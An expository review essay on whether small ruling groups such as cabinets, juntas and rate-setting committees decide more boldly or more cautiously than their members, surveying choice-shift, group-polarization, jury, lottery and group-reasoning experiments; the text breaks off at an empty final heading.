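# Do Small Ruling Groups Decide More Cautiously or More Extremely than Individuals?

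## What it means for a group to decide more boldly than its members

Small groups make many of the decisions that bind whole states and organizations. A cabinet goes to war, a junta suspends a constitution, a central bank's committee raises interest rates. A ruling group is any small set of people whose joint decision commits everyone beneath them, whether its members vote as equals or advise one leader. Since the early 1960s, psychologists, economists and political scientists have studied whether groups decide more boldly or more timidly than their members would alone. For rulers, the question is still fairly open. Saunders (2017) pointed out in *No Substitute for Experience* that although groups of officials make most foreign policy decisions, scholars know little about how their members' traits and biases combine.

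Common sense suggests that groups could decide either more cautiously or more extremely than individuals. Members may restrain one another, since anyone with an extreme plan has to persuade people who are less enthusiastic, and compromise is an easy way to end a disagreement. But members may also embolden one another. They share the blame if a plan fails, so each has less to fear, and people who already lean the same way can talk one another further in that direction, which psychologists call group polarization. According to *Choice Shifts in Groups* (Eliaz, Ray and Razin, 2006), most social psychologists before 1961 expected groups to compromise and act cautiously. Then James Stoner ran experiments in which people took riskier courses in a group than they had taken alone, and other experimenters soon reported shifts toward caution too. A gap in either direction between a group's decision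 and the average of its members' earlier private choices is called a choice shift.

### Three forms of ruling group

The word "group" covers quite different arrangements. In some, advisers talk but the leader decides. Hermann and Hermann (1989), in *Who Makes Foreign Policy Decisions and How*, illustrate this with a remark attributed to Abraham Lincoln at a cabinet meeting: "Gentlemen, the vote is eleven to one and the one has it." In others, every member's vote counts equally. When Blinder (2005) wrote *Monetary Policy by Committee*, about one in ten decisions of the Bank of England's interest-rate committee had passed by five votes to four. The inner core of a ruling party typically falls between the two. Its members are equals on paper, but one of them usually gets his way.

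Hermann, Stein and colleagues (2001), in *Resolve, Accept, or Avoid*, distinguish a deciding group from a leader with advisers by asking who has the power to commit the government's resources. If the leader alone can do so, and has not formally or tacitly handed the decision over, the others are only advising, even if they discuss it at length. Hermann and Hermann also treat a leader who lets chosen colleagues veto any decision as no longer deciding alone, and they exclude from the deciding group any formal member whose assent never matters.

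These tests are hard to apply to a party core, because the formal rules are misleading and the members have strong reasons to keep up appearances. The clearest record of hidden dominance comes from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets American interest rates by majority vote. In February 1994, as Blinder reads the transcript, a clear majority of the committee wanted to raise the rate by half a percentage point. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, insisted on a quarter of a point and a unanimous vote, and got both. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that he had convinced the others that the larger increase would jolt the financial markets.

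The committee moved half as far as most of its members wanted and exactly as far as its chairman wanted, though the vote alone would have suggested that a united committee had chosen a small step. Blinder calls such a committee "autocratically collegial". He thinks the other members still matter, because they could in principle outvote a chairman who pushed them too far, and Greenspan sometimes adjusted a proposal slightly to keep a wavering member's support. Dominance also comes in degrees. Blinder cites a statistical study of the FOMC under an earlier chairman, Arthur Burns, which attributed about half the weight in the committee's decisions to Burns and the other half to the remaining eleven voters combined.

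### Risk, extremity, consistency and quality

"Bold" is also ambiguous. It can mean risky, with a wide spread of possible outcomes, or extreme, far from the middle of the available options, and the two differ more often than one might expect. Hermann and Hermann count both very minimal activity and assertive, highly committed action as extreme. By that definition, a government that answers a border attack with total silence has made a choice as extreme as a full invasion, and silence may have the wider spread of outcomes, depending on what the attacker does next.

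Consistency over time is a separate matter of whether the group would decide the same way next month on the same facts, or after one member had left. Committees plausibly have an advantage in this respect. Blinder describes them as insurance against a lone governor with extreme preferences, and in lectures published in 1998 he guessed that group decision-making slows policy down, to society's net benefit. The slowness is doubtful, because student groups in his own later experiment decided at least as fast as individuals. But a committee can also be consistently reckless, so consistency alone is no reason to call a group cautious.

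A decision's boldness is separate from its quality, meaning how well it fits the evidence and the group's own aims. Suppose a team of doctors must choose between an experimental drug that has cured some patients and harmed others, and a conventional one that eases pain but cures nobody. For a patient who will otherwise die within weeks, the experimental drug may well be the sound choice. And a committee that cautiously leaves interest rates unchanged as a recession develops may be making a serious mistake. Blanchflower and Levin (2023), in *Diverse Views in Monetary Policy*, argue that groupthink (roughly, a push for agreement that keeps a group from judging its options well) and the sidelining of dissenters impaired rate-setting committees in the lead-up to the global financial crisis. This criticism concerns the quality of the committees' decisions, and would apply whether they had been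 too timid or too daring.

### Five members and one gamble

Even if we consider only risk, whether a group decides more boldly than its members depends on the baseline we compare it with. Suppose five people must decide together whether to accept a gamble. Each privately writes down the lowest chance of success at which they would accept, so a lower figure means a bolder person. Their figures are 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 in 10, with a mean of 4.4 and a median of 4. After talking, the group accepts the gamble at a 3 in 10 chance of success.

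This is a risky shift of 1.4 from the mean and 1 from the median. But suppose the leader is one of the two members who wrote 3, and the other four are there to advise. Then the group did what the leader would have done alone, and there is no shift. If the leader is instead the member who wrote 7, the same figures and outcome mean that the meeting moved the leader by four points, which would be a remarkable effect.

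If nobody persuades anybody and the five members simply vote according to their private figures, the gamble fails at odds of 3 in 10 because only two accept it. At 4 in 10 a third member accepts and it passes. Majority voting therefore gives 4, which is bolder than the mean because the one very cautious member raises the average but has only one vote. If the figures are reversed, to 3, 5, 6, 7 and 7, the same rule gives 6 against a mean of 5.6, which is a cautious shift, again without anyone changing their mind. Other voting rules move the result much further.

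| How the original five settle the matter | Lowest odds accepted (in 10) | Against the mean of 4.4 | Against the median of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leader whose own figure is 3 decides | 3 | 1.4 bolder | 1 bolder |
| The gamble goes ahead unless all five object | 3 | 1.4 bolder | 1 bolder |
| Simple majority vote | 4 | 0.4 bolder | no shift |
| The gamble needs the consent of all five | 7 | 2.6 more cautious | 3 more cautious |

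Real groups can produce the same illusion. In *How Individual Preferences Get Aggregated in Groups*, Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak (2013) had groups of five students make ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. The safer one paid $6.00 or $4.80, the riskier one paid $11.50 or 30 cents, and the chance of the higher prize rose from zero to 90 percent over the ten choices. Each member first submitted in secret the choices they would make for the group if they alone decided. Then the five talked face to face, with no experimenter in the room, and settled on a joint answer however they liked. To keep the private answers honest, the experimenters told everyone that there was an even chance one of those would count instead of the group's.

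Individuals chose the safer lottery 6.31 times out of ten on average, and groups 6.41 times, a tiny but statistically significant cautious shift. The median members averaged 6.44, which was not significantly different from the groups' average. Ambrus and colleagues conclude that the shift came mainly from lopsided preferences, since the median member tended to be more cautious than the average. They suggest that such lopsidedness may explain why earlier experimenters found risky shifts on some problems and cautious ones on others. They found no sign that being in a group made people more cautious regardless of their earlier preferences. Besides the median member, the most cautious and second boldest members also influenced the group's choice, but their effects roughly cancelled out.

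Group choices also varied less than individual ones, with a standard deviation of 0.86 safe choices against 1.30. This supports the idea that committees protect against extreme decisions. But the medians of members' private answers varied even less (0.73), so taking the median without any discussion would have provided the full benefit.

"Deciding alone" can mean choosing only for oneself or choosing for a whole group. In the last session, the same experimenters also asked the students to choose for themselves only, with the other four members' pay fixed. The students picked the safer lottery an average of 6.56 times when choosing for themselves and 6.29 times when choosing for the group. The session was small and the difference could be chance, but it is larger than the shift between individuals and groups in the main results. A president who decides alone still decides for other people,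 so a ruling group should be compared with a single person choosing on everyone's behalf.

Groups may still have a psychological effect on their members. Eliaz and colleagues show how the voting rule itself could produce one. Let *a* be the chance that a member's vote decides the outcome, and *b* the chance that the group chooses the safe option when her vote is not decisive. If she votes for the safe option, the gamble happens with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). If she votes for the gamble, that probability rises by *a*, whatever *b* is. A member who takes probabilities at face value and is indifferent between the two options when choosing alone should therefore also be indifferent about how to vote.

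Many people value ruling out a bad outcome completely much more than making a likely one slightly less likely, a pattern known as the Allais paradox. Suppose her vote has a 1 in 5 chance of being decisive. If the group needs unanimity to leave a safe status quo, then *b* = 1, and voting for the gamble raises its chance from zero to 20 percent. She does not want to introduce a danger that was absent, so she votes for the safe option. If the gamble goes ahead unless everyone agrees to stop it, then *b* = 0, and her vote raises its chance from 80 to 100 percent. Most of the danger was already there, so she votes for the gamble. Eliaz and colleagues prove that, within a broad class of preferences, anyone who shows the Allais paradox will also vote this way, choosing the gamble when *b* is below some threshold and the safe option when it is above. The theorem is about individual votes and does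 not measure how any actual committee behaves, but it gives a reason to ask what happens in any ruling group if its members fail to agree.

### What laboratories and archives can show

Experimenters can record every member's choice before anyone speaks, and they can assign people to groups at random. This let Ambrus and colleagues separate the effect of combining members' choices from the effect of persuasion. But they studied 130 students rather than rulers. The students played in a computer laboratory at Harvard Business School for a top lottery prize of $11.50, in sessions of about an hour and a half. None of them had picked their colleagues, could lose office, or had reason to fear another member.

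A group's composition can affect its decisions even in a laboratory, where Detlefsen and her co-authors found that male-dominated groups shifted toward riskier choices. Outside the laboratory, cabinet members are not chosen at random. In *Bureaucratic Influence in International Politics*, a review of research on officials' influence, Jost (2025) names two things that shape that influence, the criteria leaders use to select people and how centralized decisions are. Selection can make the minutes of a meeting misleading. If a leader who already wants a war appoints people who want one too, someone reading the minutes may think the advisers pushed the leader into it.

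Archives do hold the words of real rulers with real stakes. What they rarely hold is each member's private view from the morning before the meeting, and without it one cannot calculate a choice shift. Often it is unclear even who decided. Hermann and Hermann call this almost always a matter of inference. For twenty-five countries between 1959 and 1968 they did not ask specialists outright who had made a decision, since the specialists often could not know. They asked about the nature of the regime and the relations among its known policy groups, and worked out the likely decider from the answers. Beasley (2001), in *People and Processes in Foreign Policymaking*, describes sixty-five later case studies, of which 26 had a predominant leader, 24 a single group and 15 a coalition. The graduate students who did them had to record how confident they were in each judgment. (The organizers tried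 to include cases of all three kinds, so the proportions are no guide to how often each kind governs.)

Researchers can estimate the missing private views. In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024) used machine learning to score the hawkishness of 1,134 Cold War decision makers. They found that conflictual choices grew more likely as hawks came to dominate the debate, even after accounting for the leader's own disposition. This is good evidence that advisers matter. But general hawkishness is only a rough measure of what someone wanted to do in a particular crisis, and we can't observe what the leader would have decided alone.

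The FOMC's files are about as good as such records get. From 1994 its secretariat produced lightly edited transcripts from audio recordings shortly after each meeting, and the Federal Reserve releases them after five years. But they preserve only what members chose to say in front of the chairman. The votes reveal even less, because by custom members backed the chairman's proposal unless they disagreed with it fundamentally. If a member arrived in February 1994 wanting a rise of three-quarters of a point, sensed the mood and asked for half a point, the records would not show the original preference.

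## The risky-shift experiments and group polarization

Minutes rarely show what a committee's members privately wanted before they met. For his 1961 master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*, Stoner solved this problem by asking people for their own answers before letting them talk. He used choice dilemmas, short scenarios in which an imaginary person must choose between a safe course with a moderately good outcome and a risky one that would be much better if it worked.

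In the best-known story, Mr. A is an electrical engineer, married with one child, who has worked for a large electronics corporation since he left college five years ago. He has a job for life, an adequate salary and a good pension, but his pay is unlikely to rise much before he retires. At a convention, a small new company with a very uncertain future offers him a job. The starting pay is higher, and he could get a share in the ownership if the company survives competition from larger firms. The reader advises Mr. A by marking the lowest chance of the company proving sound that would justify taking the job. The choices are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 in 10, or the reader can advise him to refuse whatever the odds.

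Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) report in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* that Stoner found people considerably bolder after discussing such stories than before. This became known as the risky shift. Bem, Kogan and Wallach (1962), in *Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking*, then ran a fuller version with twelve stories, and their groups also accepted worse odds than the members had accepted alone. When members answered privately again after the discussion, their answers were bolder by the same amount, and they were still bolder two to six weeks later. People who answered twice without discussion did not shift.

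The private answers make it unlikely that members were merely being polite to one another. They are also harder to explain by how votes are combined, although a member could have privately adopted the majority's figure without hearing anything that persuaded her. Bem and colleagues found, as later experimenters did, that the members who had given the boldest answers beforehand tended to have the most influence in the discussion.

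### From risky shift to polarization

Some stories reliably made groups more cautious. In 1972 the psychologists Myers and Arenson showed that both results fitted a single rule: discussion moves people further in the direction they already lean. On this view, Stoner's groups became bolder because people already leaned toward the gamble in most of his stories.

Discussion also makes opinions that have nothing to do with risk more extreme. Moscovici and Zavalloni (1969) had French students discuss President de Gaulle, whom they already liked, and Americans, whom they already disliked. Afterward, the students liked de Gaulle more and Americans less. In another experiment, more prejudiced and less prejudiced people discussed race in separate groups, and the attitudes of the two kinds of group moved further apart. Brauer and colleagues (1995) counted more than 200 studies in which discussion polarized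 attitudes. They note that this happens only when all the members start out on the same side.

Asking whether groups are bold or cautious is therefore less useful than it seemed in 1961. A junta or cabinet whose members all lean the same way before a meeting, whether toward war or toward waiting, should lean further that way afterward.

### Why discussion might push people further

One explanation is that people hear new arguments. Suppose three friends are advising Mr. A, and each has privately thought of two reasons to take the job and one reason to stay. All three lean toward taking it, so they tend to mention the reasons in favor. If they mention only those, and the reasons are all different, each friend ends up knowing six reasons to go and one to stay. Each becomes more confident, which seems sensible, but none of them has heard the others' reasons to stay.

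Psychologists tested this persuasive-arguments theory by giving people arguments without telling them anyone else's position, and their attitudes still shifted. Other researchers found that the number of arguments and the side they favored predicted the size of the shift quite well.

According to the rival theory, social comparison, many people like to think of themselves as somewhat better than average in whatever direction their group admires. A member who considers himself daring may discover that the others are just as daring, and he then has to take a more extreme position to stay above average. If everyone does this, the whole group shifts. Experimenters tested this theory by showing people how others had answered without allowing any discussion, and that was enough to produce a shift.

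Both processes can evidently make groups shift. But in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, Burnstein and Vinokur, two of the main advocates of the arguments theory, maintained that arguments alone were enough to explain the shift. Their critics Sanders and Baron thought that comparison gave people the motive to shift and that arguments only made shifting easier.

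When all the members of a group lean the same way, the two theories predict the same thing, so most of the early experiments could not separate them. In *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, Vinokur and Burnstein tested a case where the predictions differ by forming groups of two similar-sized camps that favored opposite sides. The camps should move apart if people mainly want to outdo their own side, but together if people mainly respond to new arguments, since each camp has plenty that the other has not heard.

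In two experiments with 455 undergraduates, the opposing camps moved much closer together. The usual polarization also appeared, but it was small in comparison. The effect was larger on less popular topics, presumably because people had heard fewer of the arguments about them.

This is good evidence that arguments account for much of the effect, and it is encouraging for divided cabinets. Applying it to them requires some care, though, because an undergraduate loses nothing by giving way in an experiment, while a minister may have a department, a faction or a public promise to defend.

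Brauer and colleagues suspected a third cause, that people in discussions also listen to themselves. They put 140 students into 35 groups of four whose members broadly agreed on five political issues, and had them meet in pairs for a series of one-minute exchanges. A fixed schedule determined who spoke about what. Over 15 exchanges, a student might state her view on one issue six times and never mention another, and how often she heard about an issue was almost unrelated to how often she spoke about it.

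Stating a view more often made it more extreme. The effect was stronger in groups whose members reused one another's arguments. In a second experiment, the researchers told some groups to reuse one another's arguments and others to avoid doing so, and the first set polarized more. This plausibly matters more for rulers than for juries or students, since an inner circle may discuss the same question every week for years, though participants in the experiment repeated themselves for no longer than an afternoon.

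### Sharing the blame

Another old explanation is that people take more risks in groups because nobody bears the blame alone. Wallach, Kogan and Bem (1963), in *Diffusion of Responsibility and Level of Risk Taking in Groups*, designed an experiment to isolate this effect. They recruited 336 students at the University of Colorado, in same-sex groups of three, and let them choose the difficulty of the questions they attempted from old college entrance exams. A question that 10 percent of a comparison sample had failed paid 17 cents, and one that 90 percent had failed paid $1.50. For a typical student, every level was worth about 15 cents on average, so choosing a harder question added risk without improving the expected return.

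Each student first chose a level alone for five questions. For the next five, the experimenters separately varied whether the three students had to agree on a level and whether one of them would answer for all three, so that either all of them won or none did.

The men who kept choosing alone picked questions 2.4 percentage points harder than before. Those who had to agree on a difficulty level, but each answered and earned for himself, chose questions 5.6 points harder. Those who chose privately, knowing that a spinner might make them answer for the other two, chose questions 1.6 points easier. Being responsible for other people, by itself, made them more careful. But when the men decided together and one member answered for everyone, they shifted strongly toward harder questions. Wallach and colleagues infer that agreeing on a decision changes how responsibility feels, because a man who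 fails while carrying out a joint decision can tell himself that the others chose it too.

The results fit that interpretation, but some of the evidence is weak. The difference between 5.6 and 2.4 points was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts differences in only one direction. In one version the group could choose which member would answer, so a harder question may have been a better bet because the group could pick whoever was best at mathematics. But the shift was nearly as large when the spinner chose, so skill can't be the whole explanation. A bigger problem is that the women showed this pattern only when the group chose who would answer. The researchers suggested that money and test scores motivated women less, but they had not measured this.

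The same three psychologists reported another risky shift in *Group Decision-Making Under Risk of Aversive Consequences* (1963), where students risked physical pain as well as money. In a master's thesis at Michigan State University, *The Group Risky Shift Effect as a Function of Affective Bonds*, Runyan found two further signs that shared or lighter responsibility makes groups bolder. Groups of friends chose riskier gambles than groups of strangers, and groups making advisory decisions chose riskier gambles than groups making binding ones. The second result may apply to a leader's advisers, who can urge him to be bold without having to give the order themselves. Even so, Runyan described the earlier research on diffusion of responsibility as equivocal.

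In the voting model by Eliaz, Ray and Razin, groups can polarize without new arguments, status or blame. An undecided member who values certainty in the way the Allais paradox describes will vote for whichever option she expects the group to choose without her, so undecided members vote with the group's initial lean. The model would not explain why people stay bolder in private weeks later, when they have no vote to cast.

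### Juries and a scale without a top

Most of these experiments used students, and many used made-up dilemmas. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, in *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, ran a larger study with people eligible for jury service. They recruited 3,048 citizens of Phoenix, Arizona, and formed 509 mock juries, nearly all with six members. (The oil company Exxon paid for the research.) Each jury watched a video about one of fifteen injury cases and decided how much to punish the company responsible. In one case, a child swallowed a large quantity of allergy medicine; in another, a drunk security guard shot a circus visitor in the arm.

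Each juror first answered privately, and the jury then had half an hour to reach a unanimous answer. Jurors gave both a dollar amount of punitive damages and a punishment rating from 0 (no punishment) to 8 (extremely severe). The researchers analyzed the 401 juries that agreed on both. The table groups the fifteen cases by the size of the juries' awards, and its dollar figures are averages of the cases' median awards.

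| Cases | Severity, individuals | Severity, juries | Dollars, individuals | Dollars, juries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five highest awards | 5.06 | 5.36 | 750,000 | 3,700,000 |
| Middle five | 4.41 | 4.81 | 380,000 | 800,000 |
| Five lowest awards | 1.84 | 1.54 | 25,000 | 30,000 |

The severity ratings show ordinary polarization. Juries judged the worse conduct more harshly than their members had individually, and the milder conduct more leniently. The dollar awards, by contrast, mostly rose, and they rose most in the worst cases. In the most serious case, where a container of molten sulphur failed and injured a seaman, the median award rose from $1.5 million among individuals to $10 million among juries. In 21 percent of cases, the jury awarded at least as much as its harshest member had wanted before the discussion.

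Schkade and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale. Dollar awards have a floor at zero and no ceiling, so a modest increase in outrage can produce a huge increase in the award, while a decrease can't lower it by much. This probably explains the high awards, but it explains the low ones less well. Two of the five mildest cases had median individual awards of $50,000 and $75,000, which left plenty of room to fall. The first stayed the same and the second rose to $100,000, even though the juries rated both cases as less severe than individuals had.

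These results also count against the idea that a committee protects people from erratic decisions. The standard deviation of the juries' awards was about $14.1 million, compared with $2.7 million for the median awards of their members. Severity ratings also varied slightly more among juries than among individuals (2.37 against 2.00). The researchers found that larger awards varied more, and that this relationship was the same for individuals and juries. Most of the extra variation in jury awards therefore came from their larger size, not from noise added by deliberation.

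Rulers often decide on open-ended scales of this kind, such as how many troops to send or how long a sentence to impose. Unlike the jurors, they also tend to have a previous figure to start from. That may restrain them, since people judge quantities more consistently when they have a standard to compare with.

### Experiments with real money

Experiments on choices between lotteries with cash prizes have produced conflicting results about whether groups decide more cautiously or more extremely than individuals, even though everything about these choices is measurable.

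Harrison and colleagues had 108 students choose between safer and riskier lotteries, alone and in 36 groups that decided by majority vote. The usual measure of risk aversion was practically the same for individuals (0.57) and groups (0.59). Zhang and Casari had 40 groups of three choose by unanimous agreement and found them slightly more willing to take risks than individuals. In *Eliciting Preferences Over Risk*, Morone and Temerario (2015) tried to find out why the results differed by giving both sets of lotteries to 300 students in 100 groups. On the first set, individuals chose the safe option 40 percent of the time and groups 40.4 percent. On the second, the figures were 75.6 and 76 percent. They also calculated what a majority vote among the members would have produced, and this made no significant difference either.

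Morone and Temerario conclude that Zhang and Casari's groups became bolder because a group that failed to agree after three attempts earned nothing from that choice. A cautious member facing that threat might well accept a gamble she disliked. This guess is reasonable and supports the general point that a group's decision depends on what happens if its members can't agree. But Morone and Temerario reached it by elimination, without running groups under the threat themselves. The experiments also differed in how groups communicated. Morone and Temerario's groups talked face to face with no time limit, while Zhang and Casari's typed messages for two minutes.

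Other experiments found groups more cautious than individuals. In *Comparing Small-Group and Individual Behavior in Lottery-Choice Experiments*, Baker, Laury and Williams had the same people choose between safer and riskier lotteries alone, then in threes, then alone again. The groups chose more safe lotteries than their members had on average, and the group decision affected what members chose afterwards. But when the researchers compared groups with a separate set of individuals, the average point at which they switched to the riskier lottery did not differ significantly.

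Evidence from outside the university includes a clear shift toward risk. *From individual decisions to team decisions under risk* describes an experiment with 532 Ethiopian farmers, who each received about twice the local daily income and decided how much of it to put into an asset that would either double or halve in value. They invested 32 percent on average when deciding alone and 40 percent when deciding in pairs. Partners never met or learned each other's names, and experimenters carried spoken messages between them until they agreed. About 54 percent of pairs did not agree on the first proposal, and in those negotiations the more cautious partner was more willing to give way.

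The same pattern appeared in 1962, when bolder members had more influence over discussions of Mr. A. The farmers who took more risks were also better educated, which may have made them more convincing. But the pairs' decisions were no more spread out than the individuals', so the pairs shifted toward risk without polarizing. Ambrus and colleagues had found no such overall advantage for bolder members.

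### The canteen experiment in Kiel

Lima de Miranda, Detlefsen and Schmidt (2025), in *Can gender diversity prevent risky choice shifts?*, suggest that some of the disagreement comes from who is in the group. They approached people leaving the student canteen at the University of Kiel in Germany and formed 164 groups of three strangers. Of these groups, 41 were all women, 44 had two women and a man, 42 had two men and a woman, and 37 were all men. The recruiters did not tell anyone that the mix of sexes mattered.

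Each group had to agree on one of six lotteries. The first paid each member €4 for certain. The next four offered an even chance of a higher or a lower prize, and the risk and the average payout rose steadily up to the fifth, which paid €8 or €2. The sixth paid €9 or €1, which is riskier than the fifth and no better on average, so only someone who enjoys risk should choose it. Each person also chose privately among the same lotteries, some before the group decided and others after, but the order made no significant difference. A coin toss decided whether the private or the group choice would count.

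The average private choice was lottery number 3.48 and the average group choice was 3.58, which is no real shift. About 57 percent of groups chose the same lottery as their median member, 24 percent chose a riskier one, and 18 percent chose a safer one. Groups that moved did so by about two lotteries, so some large changes in both directions mostly cancelled out in the average.

Groups with a majority of women chose almost exactly what their members would have chosen on average (a difference of −0.07). Groups with a majority of men went 0.29 of a step further toward risk. Men had also chosen riskier lotteries than women in private, but the gap between the two kinds of group remained after the researchers allowed for that. They also tested several other ways a group might combine its members' choices, such as two of the three members forming a coalition, but none explained the gap.

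The finding is suggestive but not strong. The shift in male-majority groups was significant relative to the average member but not relative to the median member, the comparison that accounts for simple majority voting. Lima de Miranda and colleagues also warn that differences between men and women are larger in tasks that include a completely safe option, as theirs did. Leadership may be one mechanism. The researchers asked some groups whether one person had led the discussion. In male-majority groups, the people named as leaders considered themselves more willing to take risks than the other members did, while female-majority groups showed no significant difference.

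They point to the form of the task as another source of disagreement. Groups have tended to shift toward caution when choosing between pairs of lotteries, and toward risk in games where they decide how much to invest. The Ethiopian farmers fit this pattern, as do the small cautious shifts that Ambrus and colleagues found, but Zhang and Casari's groups do not. The pattern is hard to generalize to rulers, because a decision about war can be described either as a choice between two courses or as a question of how much to commit.

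### What predicts the direction of the shift

*A meta-analysis of whether groups make more risky or more cautious decisions* (2016), a conference abstract, combines 126 results from 33 articles and reports a general tendency toward risk, but does not give its size. The average also depends on which tasks researchers chose, and Stoner's popular stories mostly encouraged risk. The abstract lists conditions that affected the shift: whether the task leaned toward risk or caution, whether members knew one another's preferences, whether the decision affected them personally, and the culture in which the experiment took place.

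The members' initial lean is the best supported of these, and its effect was strong in the juries. When the jurors' average severity rating was 7 or more out of 8, every jury awarded at least as much as its harshest member had proposed. When the average was below 1, no jury awarded more than its most lenient member had proposed, though this result is less impressive because many of those members had presumably proposed zero. Initial lean is a weaker guide with lotteries, where most of the Kiel groups made the same choice as their median member. This may be because people have less to argue about when considering an even chance of €8 or €2 than when judging a company's conduct.

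A group's composition matters partly because it determines which way the members lean before discussion. If a leader appoints people who think as he does, discussion tends to polarize them, but if he appoints two opposed camps of similar size, they may converge, as Vinokur and Burnstein's students did. Composition can also affect whose views carry weight. If the boldest members talk most and the cautious ones give way, as among the farmers, a group whose private opinions are evenly balanced could still take more risk than its average member wanted.

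In the social-comparison experiments, knowing what the others thought could produce a shift even when nobody argued. This knowledge should also matter in the voting model, because an undecided member has to guess what her colleagues will do. Procedure therefore has some importance. If ministers write down their views before anyone speaks, the first speaker cannot influence those answers. But if the answers are then read aloud, the members of a like-minded cabinet will learn exactly how much they agree, and judging by the experiments, that could be enough to make their position more extreme.

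## Reasoning and strategy experiments in which groups beat individuals, and where they fail

There is no correct answer to whether someone should take an even chance of €8 or €2, so lottery experiments can show that a group is bolder than its members but not that it is wiser. To test that, psychologists use puzzles that have a correct answer. One of the best known is Peter Wason's selection task, from the 1960s. Participants see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, and are told that each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must say which cards they need to turn over to test the claim that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

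The answer is E and 7, but many people pick E and 4. A vowel on the back of the 7 would disprove the claim, while nothing on the back of the 4 could, because the claim doesn't cover consonants. In *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), Moshman and Geil gave the task to 143 undergraduates, of whom 32 worked alone and the rest formed 20 groups of five or six. Nine percent of the individuals solved it, compared with 75 percent of the groups. Later experiments found smaller but still large gaps. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) reported 9 percent for individuals and 50 percent for groups, and Mercier and colleagues (2016) reported 20 and 63 percent.

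### The truth-wins benchmark

Groups should do somewhat better on such puzzles even if discussion doesn't improve anyone's reasoning, because a group of five has five chances of including someone who can find the answer alone. If the answer is easy to demonstrate, that person only has to show it to the others. Psychologists call this "truth wins".

In 1955 Lorge and Solomon turned the idea into a benchmark. If one person solves the problem with probability *p*, all *n* members of a group fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the group should succeed with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.2 and *n* is 5, the chance that all five fail is 0.8^5, or about 0.33, so the group should succeed about 67 percent of the time. A group that does worse than this is wasting some of its members' ability.

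Cooper and Kagel (2004), in *Are Two Heads Better than One?*, report that groups usually fell short of the truth-wins benchmark, sometimes matched it, and very rarely exceeded it. In 1932, Marjorie Shaw had found that groups of four solved more puzzles than individuals did, such as getting three missionaries and three cannibals across a river in a small boat. Psychologists changed their minds about groups after Lorge and Solomon compared her results with the benchmark and other researchers did the same for similar experiments. They blamed members who left the work to others, and the difficulty of combining what each person contributed.

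Moshman and Geil's groups look like an exception. If 9 percent of individuals can solve the task, truth wins predicts that 38 percent of groups of five and 43 percent of groups of six will solve it. In fact, 75 percent did. Moshman and Geil attributed this success to reasoning together rather than to imitation or pressure. But the 9 percent is only three people out of 32. If the true figure were 20 percent, as in Mercier's experiment, the prediction would be between 67 and 74 percent, and discussion would have added very little. So the groups clearly beat their average member, but it is less certain that they beat their best one.

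Even in logic, the advantage may depend on the kind of problem. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, asked 239 Argentinian undergraduates to judge whether conclusions followed from their premises. Groups did better than individuals overall, but not significantly better on the invalid arguments. One such argument might be that all flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers. Because the conclusion is true, the bad reasoning is easy to miss, and perhaps harder for one member to show the others.

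### Reasoning about a rival

Rulers also have to anticipate what their opponents will do. Cooper and Kagel tested this with a signaling game, in which one player knows something that the other has to infer from the first player's behavior. A company that dominates a market has either low or high costs, with equal probability, and only the company knows which. It chooses an output from 1 to 7. A potential rival sees the output and decides whether to enter the market.

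In the harder version of the game, the rival earns 500 by entering against a high-cost company, 200 by entering against a low-cost one, and 250 by staying out. If the rival can't tell the company's costs from its output, entering earns 350 on average, so the rival should enter. A low-cost company therefore needs to prove that its costs are low. The table gives the company's earnings for the most important choices, in the experiment's currency.

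| Company and output | Rival enters | Rival stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost, output 4 | 352 | 628 |
| Low-cost, output 6 | 316 | 592 |
| High-cost, output 2 | 168 | 444 |
| High-cost, output 4 | 132 | 408 |
| High-cost, output 6 | −188 | −38 |

A low-cost company that ignores the rival will choose 4, which pays best in both columns. But a high-cost company can afford to choose 4 too, so the rival learns little from that output. A high-cost company would lose money at 6 whatever the rival did. By choosing 6, the low-cost company gives up 36 but shows that its costs are low. If this keeps out a rival who would have entered at 4, the company earns 592 instead of 352.

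Ohio State University students played the game many times, either alone or in pairs who exchanged instant messages. Both mostly began with the naive choice, but pairs learned faster. In the second block of games for experienced players, 88.4 percent of low-cost pairs played strategically (choosing 5, 6 or 7), while the truth-wins benchmark predicted 70.6 percent. Some of this success came from stronger incentives, since rivals in the pairs' games punished the naive choice more heavily. Cooper and Kagel estimate that 63.4 percent of pairs would have played strategically if they had faced the same incentives as individuals, roughly in line with the benchmark. In an easier version of the game, pairs did only slightly better than individuals and fell short of the benchmark.

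The pairs' advantage was greatest when the rules changed. Some students first played the easier version, in which high-cost companies learned to imitate low-cost ones by choosing 4. Then the experimenters raised the rival's profits from entry, so that low-cost companies had to learn to distinguish themselves from high-cost ones. Individuals with this experience did worse at first than beginners, apparently because they had to unlearn their habits. Experienced pairs did better than beginners, and they beat the truth-wins benchmark even after Cooper and Kagel allowed for the difference in incentives during the first two blocks of games.

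The messages suggest why. Many pairs worked out how their output would look to the rival, and those pairs rarely went back to naive play. Of the pairs who had discussed the rival's point of view, none of the 27 in the easier game went back, and only one of the 15 in the harder game did. Confused partners also rarely talked more perceptive ones out of a good strategy. Coders found this in only about 1 percent of cases.

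Cooper and Kagel add that truth wins may be too low a benchmark when a problem has several steps. Suppose a problem requires two insights, and each person has an even chance of having each one. Someone working alone has both a quarter of the time, so truth wins predicts that 44 percent of pairs will succeed, because at least one partner would solve the problem alone. But two partners who would each fail alone can succeed together if each supplies the insight the other lacks. At least one of them has any given insight 75 percent of the time, so together they can have both 56 percent of the time.

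### Guessing what others will guess

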